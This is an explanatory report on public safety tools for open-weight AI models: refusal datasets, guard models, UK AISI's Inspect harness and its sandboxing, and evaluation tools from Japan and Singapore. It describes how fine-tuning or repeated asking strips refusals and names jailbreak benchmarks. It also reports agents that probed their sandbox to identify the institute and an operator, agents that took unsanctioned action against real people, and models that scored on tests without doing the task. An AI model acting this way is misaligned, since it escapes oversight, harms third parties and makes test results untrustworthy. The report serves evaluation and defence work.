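# Public Safety Tools for Open-Weight AI Models

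## Open-weight models, their safeguards and the safety institutes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Public bodies (governments and organisations funded mainly by them) in Britain, Japan and Singapore have started to publish free safety tools that suit such models. Some are collections of examples for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Others are classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs, or software for testing models. Whether the state should supply these tools is a hard question, because the freedom that makes open-weight models useful also lets users remove most of the safeguards added to them.

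### What changes when the weights are public

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's software repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly. The model's abilities are stored in the weights, as is its tendency to decline some requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, where customers send text and receive text back. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, so other people can download them and run the model on their own machines.

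*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer no longer sees who uses the model or for what, so it cannot ban anyone. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model. They can also change the model itself, most often by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. The developer also cannot recall the model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI took the file down.

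Open weights also have benefits. In its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data back to the provider, and adapt it to its own task. The organisation can also rely on the model staying the same, because the provider cannot alter or retire it.

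### One harmful request, followed twice

Suppose someone wants working ransomware, a program that encrypts a firm's files so that a criminal can demand payment, and first asks a hosted model for it. The request comes from an account, and the developer may know who holds it. A classifier reads the request and may block it before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model will probably decline, because its developer trained it to. If clever wording gets past the model too, a second classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also monitor use, so thirty rewordings of the same request in one evening may attract attention and get the account closed. If one wording works reliably, the developer can fix the weakness for all users.

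If the same person downloads an open-weight model, there is no account, nobody else sees the requests, and the person can choose not to run the classifiers, which are separate programs. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which is stored in the weights and so comes with the download, but it may not hold for long. When the UK AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). The testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

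Removing a more persistent refusal takes a little more work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a person can undo current fine-tuning defences, including those designed to resist removal, in minutes with a few dozen training examples. They may not even need to, since Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

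Safeguards built into open-weight models lack tamper resistance, the ability to survive later changes to the model's weights. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is much lower, at several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjusting the weights). They add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Some developers filter hazardous material out of the training data because knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add than suppressed knowledge is to recover.

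Unlike the would-be extortionist, many people who use an open-weight model don't control the machine it runs on. A bank, for example, might build a customer chatbot on a downloaded model. The bank is then a downstream developer, someone who builds a product or a modified model on a model released by another. It can remove any filter it likes, but its customers can't, because they send text to the bank's server and get text back, as they would with a hosted model. So when researchers write that "users" can disable a safeguard, they mean whoever runs the weights, which may be a company with good reason to leave the safeguard on.

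### Refusal training, guard models and evaluation harnesses

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or output. Two kinds of safeguard matter most for public supply, along with one kind of tool that is not a safeguard.

Refusal training is further training on examples that teach a model to decline harmful requests or answer them carefully. A public body can help by publishing a dataset, typically of harmful questions paired with the desired answers. The dataset has no effect until a developer fine-tunes a model on it.

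A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It comes as its own set of weights. The downstream developer has to run it alongside the main model, pay for the extra computing, and decide what happens when it flags something.

An evaluation harness is a code library that runs a set of tests on a model, scores the answers and records the results. UK AISI's Inspect is one example. Testing a model does not change how dangerous it is, so a harness is useful only when people use the results to make decisions. A good score can also create false assurance, which is more confidence in a system's safety than the underlying test or safeguard supports.

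A public body can keep a private copy of any of these or contribute to the shared project that others build from. Programmers call the second option upstreaming, and it is routine with code. Someone proposes a change, the maintainer (the person or body that fixes, updates and accepts changes to the project) reviews it, and everyone who installs the next version gets it. A harness suits this process well. An institute that writes a test for fraud in Japanese, for example, can add it to the library, and a laboratory elsewhere can run it the following week.

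A refusal dataset fits less well. Adding examples to a shared collection is easy, but they change a model only if its developer includes them in the next round of training, and copies already downloaded stay as they were. Guard models fit least well, because a maintainer can usually combine two teams' edits to a program line by line but can't do that with two retrained versions of a classifier, which are large files of numbers. In practice, a contributor either supplies training examples or publishes a rival version, and somebody still has to retrain and retest the classifier as slang and patterns of abuse change.

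### How UK AISI sorts the defences

The UK AI Security Institute divides the measures available for open-weight models into three groups: those inside the model, those around it, and the developer's decisions about it.

| Group | What belongs to it | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Curating the training data; tamper-resistant fine-tuning; marks and traces that identify a model and its descendants | Travels with the model, though a user can try to train it away or get round it |
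| Scaffolding-based | Tools that monitor inputs, outputs and the model's reasoning, and can intervene; watermarks and metadata on generated content | A user can leave it out |
| Procedural | Full-access audits; documentation; release in stages; checks on customers; withdrawing or replacing a model; not publishing the weights | Works mostly before release; withdrawal only slows the spread |

Refusal data is a model-based measure, guard models are part of the scaffolding, and a harness is equipment for audits. UK AISI's safeguards researchers rated each technique, describing the ratings as best guesses. The two they considered most important were curating training data, which lowers the risk of releasing a model, and full-access audits, which measure that risk. In a full-access audit, the tester can retrain the model as an attacker would, instead of only asking it questions. Ordinary refusal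 data and guard models were not in the top two, so a government that publishes them is probably not working on what would do most to stop a determined attacker, though its own experts may well consider the work useful.

UK AISI does see a use for safeguards that are separable from the model. It accepts that users can "trivially" disable them, but argues that they still protect against accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated people, and that they give downstream developers something to build into products. The bank, for example, does not want its chatbot to accidentally harm a distressed customer by giving dangerous advice, and a ready-made filter saves it from having to write one.

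The point about unsophisticated misuse seems weaker. A novice who can't fine-tune a model can still download one whose safeguards someone else has removed, and UK AISI hasn't measured how many people give up at the default settings. Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI and so aren't independent of it, also call external filters very valuable to release alongside a model. But they leave filters out of their 16 open problems because filters are just as common on closed models and raise no research question specific to open weights. They also leave out ordinary safety fine-tuning, which has no special tamper resistance.

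### The institutes and the other public bodies

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It evaluates risks to national security and public safety, works on safeguards, and has more than 100 technical staff.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though its older assessments still carry the name CAISI. The new wording matches an order from President Trump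 at the end of September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses "adversary" systems, including for hidden backdoors, so its remit includes Chinese open-weight models.

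Japan set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 to study evaluation methods and standards, act as a national hub and work with institutes abroad. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), and the secretariat is inside IPA, a government agency for information technology. J-AISI is not a regulator and issues neither fines nor approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 staff, some of them part-time, compared with about 60 at CAISI and 200 at UK AISI. In December 2025 the Japanese cabinet adopted a plan to roughly double J-AISI's staff immediately.

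In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute, which researches testing and safer model design. All four countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group that Britain currently coordinates.

Many of the tools come from public bodies other than safety institutes. GovTech Singapore, the Government Technology Agency, builds digital services for the Singaporean state, so it has its own applications to protect. AI Singapore is a national research and development programme. In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics and the research institute RIKEN are partners of J-AISI but separate from it.

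### How far open-weight models trail

The weakness of these safeguards matters more because open-weight models appear to be only months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that they trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Its internal tests had put the gap at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The method was to match each open model with a closed model that performs about equally well and count the months between their release dates. One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. A technically minded beginner can typically solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest call for ten or more years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which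 the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the cyber frontier.

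The four and the seven are separate results for the same model, GLM-5.2, not the ends of an error bar. V4-Pro's lag on this range was longer than the headline suggests. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they contain no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly worse than they are. CAISI, another government team, reached a similar result using a different method. It judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities, not just its hacking, to be close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, about six months earlier.

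The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, one full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

UK AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix things before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. It does not claim that the gap will hold. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed, and it says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will repeat them. If they did so with the same lag, open-weight equivalents would have been due between August and November 2026.

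## Inspect, the British evaluation harness

Inspect is a free Python library for testing language models. The UK AI Security Institute wrote it for its own staff and uses it for many of its tests of leading models. Inspect handles a downloaded model in much the same way as one accessed through a company's API, so it suits open-weight models well.

### From the first release to the Engineering Playbook

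The UK AI Security Institute uploaded the first installable version of Inspect on 3 April 2024, according to the release history in its *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). The institute now says it opened the code to the public in May 2024, but its *Updates on AISI's work* dates the announcement 21 April.

Inspect has an MIT licence. As the open-source news site It's FOSS pointed out at the time, anyone may copy, modify, merge, publish and distribute the code. The only condition is that they keep the copyright notice. A company can therefore improve its own copy without contributing the changes back to Inspect.

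JJ Allaire, the engineer who created Inspect, had earlier worked on RStudio and Quarto, two open-source tools for data analysis and publishing. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, gave trust as a main reason for releasing the code, since outsiders can check the institute's methods, and governments and AI companies can work on a common foundation. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) adds that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wanted to give something back to open-source AI developers. The research group EleutherAI and OpenAI had both published harnesses before Inspect, so the article is wrong to call it the first open-source AI evaluation tool, but it may well have been the first backed by a government.

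Three larger additions followed. In November 2024 the institute and two partners launched Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. In August 2025 it published a toolkit for isolating models that run code, and in June 2026 it published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure. Inspect itself changes often, with ten new versions in September 2026. Users get bug fixes quickly, but anyone comparing two scores needs to know which version produced each.

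### One evaluation, from request to score

In this example, a bank builds a customer chatbot on a downloaded model and wants to know before launch how often the model refuses to help with crime. The numbers are invented, but the components come from the UK AI Security Institute's manual, *Inspect*.

The bank first needs a dataset, which is usually a table with two columns. The "input" column holds 200 harmful requests, such as how to forge a payslip or talk a pensioner out of their savings. The "target" column holds either the correct answer or guidance for whoever marks the answers. There is no single correct refusal, so the bank writes guidance that an answer counts as a refusal if it gives no usable help with the crime, however politely it is worded.

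The next part, the solver, gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends each request and collects the reply. Others rewrite the prompt, hold a conversation over several turns, have the model criticise its own draft, or give it tools. A tester can chain solvers together. The bank should include the standing instructions its chatbot will have in service, because they can change how often the model refuses. The bank can run the model on its own machine through common software such as Hugging Face's libraries, vLLM or Ollama. To run the same test on a hosted model, it mainly changes the model's name in the command and supplies an access key.

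A scorer then marks the replies. For multiple-choice questions it can compare text. Here the bank uses a second model, which reads each request, reply and piece of guidance and marks the reply "refused" or "complied". Inspect logs everything, and a viewer lets the bank's staff open any of the 200 cases and read what happened.

Suppose the second model marks 164 of the 200 replies as refusals. The refusal rate is 82%, and the usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

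$$0.82 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200}} = 0.82 \pm 0.053$$

or roughly 77% to 87%.

The interval covers only the variation expected between different sets of 200 requests of the same kind. It doesn't cover mistakes by the second model, which can be larger. If the tested model refused 146 requests and helped with the other 54, but the second model counted 18 of those 54 replies as refusals because they opened with an apology, the log would show 164 refusals. The true rate would be 73%, which is outside the interval. The bank can catch such mistakes by having a person read a random sample of the verdicts, which the log makes fairly quick.

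If the model had an 82% chance of refusing any request on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would refuse five times in a row only 37% of the time. Real models are more consistent, refusing some requests every time and answering others every time, but testing each request once still overstates how reliably a model will refuse persistent customers. The bank could ask each question five times, but it shouldn't treat the 1,000 replies as separate requests, which would shrink the margin of error to about 2.4 points without justification.

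It also needs harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to report money laundering, because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on the first test. These figures are reliable only if the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

For an open-weight model, the most informative step may be to rerun the test on an altered copy. A tester fine-tunes the model on a few dozen examples of compliance, as an attacker would, and gives it the same 200 requests. If the refusal rate falls from 82% to 6%, the first figure applies to the bank's chatbot, where customers can't change the weights, but is of very little use for judging what a criminal could do with the same download. Inspect makes the comparison easy because everything except the model stays fixed. But the tester has to think of making the comparison and must fine-tune the model with other software.

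### When the model runs code

In the refusal test, the model only produces text. Many of the UK AI Security Institute's tests involve agents, models that use tools and run commands to complete a task. Those commands could damage the tester's own systems. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the institute's solution, which is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

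Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When the agent wants to run a program, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox, and the output comes back to the model. Inspect is supposed to start everything that happens inside the sandbox. The institute acknowledges that an agent might one day produce output designed to interfere with Inspect's code, and says it is working on defences.

The toolkit has three plugins. The Docker Compose plugin runs containers, which are lightweight isolated environments, and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles larger simulated networks and starts or stops containers as needed. The Proxmox plugin is for high-risk tests and provides complete virtual machines, which are harder to break out of than containers. The accompanying guide lists three things for testers to consider separately: which tools the agent gets, how well the sandbox protects the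 host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network. A coding exercise may need little more than a container without internet access, while a test of hacking ability requires more care on all three.

The institute's later work shows how hard it is to isolate agents. In April 2026 it reported that an agent called OpenClaw, sandboxed on its research platform, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite countermeasures. Later in the year the institute disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It published security changes on 1 October, along with a list of work still to do. This doesn't establish a fault in Inspect's code, but if the institute that wrote it can have an incident like this, a small team that installs it shouldn't consider its containment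 work finished.

### Ready-made tests

Inspect Evals is a collection of published tests adapted to run in Inspect with a single command. It saves users most of the work of writing good tests, which takes much longer than running them, and it replaces research code that its authors have often stopped maintaining. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper by the collection's maintainers, reports more than 70 tests by July 2025. The institute now reports more than 200.

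That number probably includes some double counting. The catalogue on Inspect's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, lists tests from both Inspect Evals and Inspect Harbor, a separate package by Allaire's organisation, Meridian Labs. It includes both packages' versions of several tests, such as StrongREJECT and the programming test SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the catalogue concerns ability in coding, science, mathematics and so on, but some of it bears directly on safeguards:

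- StrongREJECT measures how easily a model gives in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its refusals. The Inspect Evals version has 324 samples.
- The Art of Saying No has 1,001 samples that test whether a model declines when it should.
- AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on risk categories in government regulations and company policies.
- WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a rough measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

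Unlike the others, WMDP can detect hazardous knowledge even if the model would refuse to share it, which arguably makes it the most useful of these benchmarks for open weights. Passing a multiple-choice exam still falls far short of showing that a model can help someone make a weapon.

Publishing a test also has a drawback, because AI companies can train on it. Jay Bailey, the head of technology and standards at Inspect Evals, argues that anyone releasing a test should ask whether they would mind this. They might mind for a test of advanced mathematics, since a higher score would no longer indicate greater ability. The answer is less clear for a refusal test. Training on its questions might make a model refuse more reliably, or it might only teach the model those particular questions, and the score alone can't show which.

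### The Engineering Playbook

By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had found that the harness was the easy part to share. Teams also needed computers, security and a way to control spending, and each was building these from scratch. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the work into five layers, explains each one, and links to code where the institute has released it.

| Layer | What it provides |
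|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for building tests that others can repeat and compare across models |
| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the test |
| Connect | A checkpoint between researchers and model providers, to keep records of use and limit costs |
| Run | The researcher's working platform: machine, data, computing power and a way to put applications into use |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest open-weight models |

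A team can adopt one layer and ignore the others. The institute also suggests using all five as a plan for "building their own AISI", which would mainly interest governments and large research groups.

The Scale layer is the most directly relevant to open weights, because the largest models are too big for most organisations to run. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, plus the memory it uses while answering. Each node of Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful computers in Britain, has around 864 gigabytes, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The model would therefore need at least two nodes and software that splits the work between them. A tester could rent access to the same model from a hosting company instead, but usually couldn't retrain it freely or examine its internal workings,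 as a full-access audit requires. The Playbook can explain how to host such a model, but testers still need access to hardware that can run it.

The Isolate layer describes practice as of June 2026, before the institute disclosed the incident in its hacking tests. The institute has promised to keep the Playbook up to date.

### Who maintains the code

The government owns the repository, and the package lists the UK AI Security Institute as its author. Allaire, a staff engineer at the institute in 2024, had left by June 2026, when the institute described Allaire as the creator of Inspect and founder of Meridian Labs. The institute's engineers also still work on the code. One of them, Remedios, describes Inspect as a framework "we build there".

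A few people have submitted most of the proposed changes to Inspect. By about late August 2025, 155 accounts had submitted 1,613 proposals, according to *inspect-ai* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Two accounts in Allaire's name had submitted 655 of them, or 41%, and one other account had submitted 345. Proposals were accepted or closed in about a day on average. The institute counted more than 240 contributors by June 2026, up from just over 50 in November 2024, but such counts include people who fixed only one line.

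Such concentration is common in open-source software and has probably helped to keep Inspect coherent, but it is also a risk for a government that relies on Inspect. JJ Allaire's profile on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists 15 projects, including Inspect and Inspect Evals. In August 2025, only two accounts could publish new versions of Inspect, which reach every user who updates.

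Outside contributors can do substantial work on Inspect. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, Duong reports 56 accepted changes across the Inspect projects, half of them to Inspect itself. The changes include support for new agents and for editing scores after a run. Meridian Labs based its Inspect Harbor package on one of Duong's contributions.

Inspect Evals has different maintainers. Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, co-founded it with the institute and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and managed it under contract from January 2025. By November 2026 another London non-profit, Generality Labs, had taken over, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Its staff now accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that demonstrate it. People with a new test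 can keep the code themselves and list the test in a public register.

Stricter control may be a reasonable response to the quality problems that users had reported. In September 2025 six staff at the UK institute and two at CAISI, its American counterpart, sent detailed feedback to the maintainers. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding application from that autumn, summarises the complaints. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for instance because a tool was badly set up or the model found a way to score points without doing the task. Updates to other software could change how a test behaved without anyone noticing. Users didn't fully trust the tests, so they repeated the checks themselves, although a shared library is meant to avoid such duplication.

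### Who pays

British taxpayers fund the institute's staff and therefore at least part of the work on Inspect. There appears to be no public figure for Inspect's cost or for any payment from the institute to Meridian Labs.

More is known about Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact valued the work it had delivered under its government contracts by autumn 2025 at about £110,000, including some related work that it couldn't separate out. It expected another £53,000 for September to November. It had asked for enough money to grow from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT in the price left it with 1.2. It estimated that this provided about two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on time. Private donors then covered the shortfall with $50,000 through Manifund, a site for charitable grants.

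One of those donors was Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which uses Inspect. Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions. Hobbhahn also directed two $10,000 grants to Duong's work, but Duong still reported five months without pay. These are small sums for software that two governments use to test the most advanced AI models. The arrangement has worked so far partly because individuals kept stepping in, and nobody is obliged to do so again. It is unclear who pays Generality Labs.

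### Who uses Inspect

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, gave the fullest account of switching to Inspect. In late 2024, after a three-month trial, it dropped its own harness and said it would build all new tests in Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also lists the drawbacks its engineers expected: losing some control over design, waiting longer for new features and spending perhaps weeks moving old tests across. They also disliked Inspect's less strict checking of data types, because such checks catch programming errors early. They switched mostly for the chance to share tests with other groups and for the quality of Allaire's team, which sometimes added a feature the morning after they asked for it.

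The institute later quoted Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", which were secure sandboxes and tools for studying a model's internals. But Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to gain such features. Inspect did gain sandboxes the following August, when the institute released its sandboxing toolkit. The institute also helped Apollo, CAISI and METR adopt the toolkit.

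By June 2026, METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect for running tests in the cloud. One of its engineers called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. The UK institute says that other government bodies have adopted Inspect and the sandboxes, but doesn't name them. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that its staff showed the Playbook to fellow members of the international network of institutes in Seoul in July 2026, but this doesn't show that any of them adopted it. Japan and Singapore have their own testing tools, which are aimed more at companies.

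Inspect's public counts have grown steadily. The GitHub figures below come from Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* for 2024, the later Ecosyste.ms page for 2025 and Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai* for 2026. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the project, often made to change it. The latest download figure is from pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*.

| Date | Stars | Forks | Downloads in the previous month |
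|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 596 | 108 | n/a |
| August 2025 | 1,281 | 286 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,170 | 550 | n/a |
| August or September 2026 | n/a | n/a | 3.7 million |

Total downloads had reached 115.5 million by the last of these dates. This figure doesn't measure the number of users, because it includes automated systems that reinstall the package every time they run, and these probably make up most of it. The breakdown by version on the same page adds up to about 24 million downloads in a quarter, so if the periods overlap, the two earlier months averaged around 10 million each before the drop to 3.7 million. The number of people using Inspect is unlikely to have fallen that much in a month. Inspect Evals is smaller, with about 456,000 downloads a month and 687 stars in 2026, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*.

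All the users named so far test models that somebody else has trained. There is little evidence that open-weight developers use Inspect before they release a model. The institute said in 2024 that leading AI companies had contributed code, and its list of extensions includes Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, made by Anthropic, which doesn't release the weights of its main models. The list also includes Hugging Face's Evaljobs, which lets people run Inspect tests on rented processors and publish the results. Evaljobs would suit an open-weight developer, but its inclusion isn't evidence that any developer has used it to decide whether a model was ready for release.

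Some developers may well run Inspect privately, since the licence doesn't require them to tell anyone. A developer could show that it had done so by naming the tests and the version of Inspect in the model's documentation and publishing the logs. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then repeat the run.

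## Testing tools for companies in Japan and Singapore

Public bodies in Japan and Singapore have aimed their testing tools at companies that offer customers a chatbot or similar product, whereas Inspect's known users are mostly specialist testers. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) released its AI Safety Evaluation Environment in September 2025, and Singapore's Project Moonshot dates from May 2024. Both are free and open source, and a company can use either to test a product built on an open-weight model, such as the bank's chatbot.

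### From a guide to a tool

In September 2024, after surveying existing tools including Inspect and Moonshot, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published a guide to what companies should consider when they test a system that contains a language model. To use it, companies had to turn its general advice into test questions and marking rules, which took specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error. J-AISI saw this as an obstacle to wider testing, so it built a tool that follows the guide. It calls the tool a "reference implementation", meaning a working example that companies can run as it is or adapt into a tool of their own. It also hopes the tool will show other governments more concretely what Japan means by AI safety.

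The guide has ten "perspectives", each with a goal. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.10) Summary* (2025), the version in force when the tool came out, gives them roughly as follows.

| Perspective | Goal |
|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system can hold back harmful information, such as help with terrorism or crime, and offensive language |
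| Misinformation and manipulation | There is a way to check facts, and the system does not steer users' decisions |
| Fairness and inclusion | Output is free of harmful bias and all users can understand it |
| High-risk and unintended use | Use outside the intended purpose causes no harm |
| Privacy protection | The system protects data according to its importance |
| Security | Attackers cannot extract secrets, or alter or stop the system |
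| Explainability | People can check the grounds for an output, within technical reason |
| Robustness | Output stays stable when input is hostile, garbled or wrong |
| Data quality | Data is in good order and its history is on record |
| Verifiability | People can examine the system at every stage from training to use |

This list is wider than the one the UK AI Security Institute works from. For example, the institute has said since early 2025 that it does not cover bias.

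The tool has two parts because a chatbot's replies can't reveal everything on the list, such as whether the company keeps proper records of its data. The first part automatically puts questions to the system, and the release version came with 258 of them. In the second, a person fills in a 92-item checklist on topics such as operating procedures and accountability. Staff can do both in a graphical interface, and companies that tried the tool said this made it easier to get started.

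### Toxic output, from guideline to score

Suppose the bank wants to test its chatbot on the first perspective, whose guideline is that the system can control harmful output, including information about crime. J-AISI tests this with questions, each paired with a policy for the reply. In an invented example, a customer asks how to keep drawing a dead parent's pension. Under the policy, the chatbot should decline to explain how, but it may say how to report the death. The tool sends the question to the chatbot, and a second AI model decides whether the reply follows the policy, so the test can run without human intervention.

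The share of acceptable replies counts towards the score for toxic output. J-AISI set the weight of each question and checklist item in advance. The bank sees its ten scores on a radar chart with one spoke for each perspective.

The tool doesn't cover everything in the guide. For example, one of the guide's examples of toxic output is a picture and a text that are harmless separately but harmful together, and the tool handles only text. The July 2026 edition of the guide, outlined in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), also adds a category called "observation and control" for AI agents. It covers what agents do on their own initiative and how they interact with outside systems. The original tool can't observe most of this behaviour because it was designed for question-and-answer tests. J-AISI drew up the additions from more than 200 descriptions of risks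 in 34 publications.

J-AISI set no pass mark because the level of safety a product needs depends on its purpose. It mainly intends companies to compare the same system before and after a change. Even that comparison needs care, because the 258 questions average only about 26 per perspective. Suppose the chatbot gives acceptable replies to 20 of 26 questions, and after the bank adds a guard model, it passes those 20 and four more. The score rises from 77% to 92%, but a model's replies vary from run to run. If the guard model had no effect, and each of the four changed results was equally likely to go either way, all four would still go the same way one time in eight. The bank should repeat the test several times before and after the change, and preferably use more questions.

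The bank can import its own questions from a spreadsheet and write its own checklist items for some or all of the ten perspectives. It then also chooses how much the questions and the checklist each contribute to the score. If it weights them equally, a chatbot that passes only 60% of the questions can still score 80 out of 100 if staff tick every box on the checklist. Anyone who receives such a score from a supplier should ask for the two parts separately.

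### What the companies said

In October 2025, a month after the release, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) set up a task force to work out how to improve the tool. The institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) names eleven of the member companies: SB Intuitions, NTT, NTT DATA Group, NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS, Citadel AI, NEC, Nomura Research Institute, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks, Microsoft and Ridge-i. Mitsubishi Research Institute chaired the discussions.

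The group met six times, once a month until March 2026. Members tried the tool and reported mainly on how it would fit into their business and which functions it lacked. They left development work for later. The project also interviewed four outside experts, three of them lawyers or legal scholars. J-AISI chose companies with experience of AI and an interest in the tool, and Citadel AI has a testing tool of its own. The findings are therefore a good guide to what well-resourced technology companies want, but probably a poorer one to what would help a small firm with no AI specialists.

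The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published the full findings in Japanese on 15 April 2026, in *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書* (2026). Task force members thought that comprehensive guidance should come first, with the tool as one way of following it. Their companies didn't know how much testing would satisfy managers, customers or auditors, and couldn't work this out from a score without a threshold. Some members wanted an absolute standard. The task force treated this as a question for the medium to long term, because someone would have to justify the threshold and get society to accept it. Another proposal was to separate failures that no product should ever have from those that matter more in some products than in others. At present, a company can't change the weights of J-AISI's own questions.

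Members also found too few ready-made datasets for particular uses. J-AISI wrote its questions to suit any industry, so they don't cover any one industry in depth. The companies wanted examples of what Japanese law permits and forbids in medicine, law and finance, as well as questions about public morals and risks to different age groups. They asked for help writing their own datasets and for somewhere to share them.

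Such datasets need upkeep because attack methods change and questions must be replaced once models have trained on them. The report lists this upkeep as a future task but doesn't assign it to anyone or estimate its cost. Companies wanted public bodies to provide more test data, especially in Japanese, and to update their guidelines predictably. The report also notes that uniform standards could make testing less effective and that attackers could exploit shared information.

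Members made several requests about the tests themselves. Tests that ask single questions miss attacks that unfold over a conversation. A single AI judge has its own biases, so members suggested using several judges and asking each question more than once. They also wanted to know which part of a system had caused a failure, because a chatbot may combine a model with document search, outside software and filters. Suppliers can update some of these parts without the company noticing, but not a model that the company has downloaded and runs itself.

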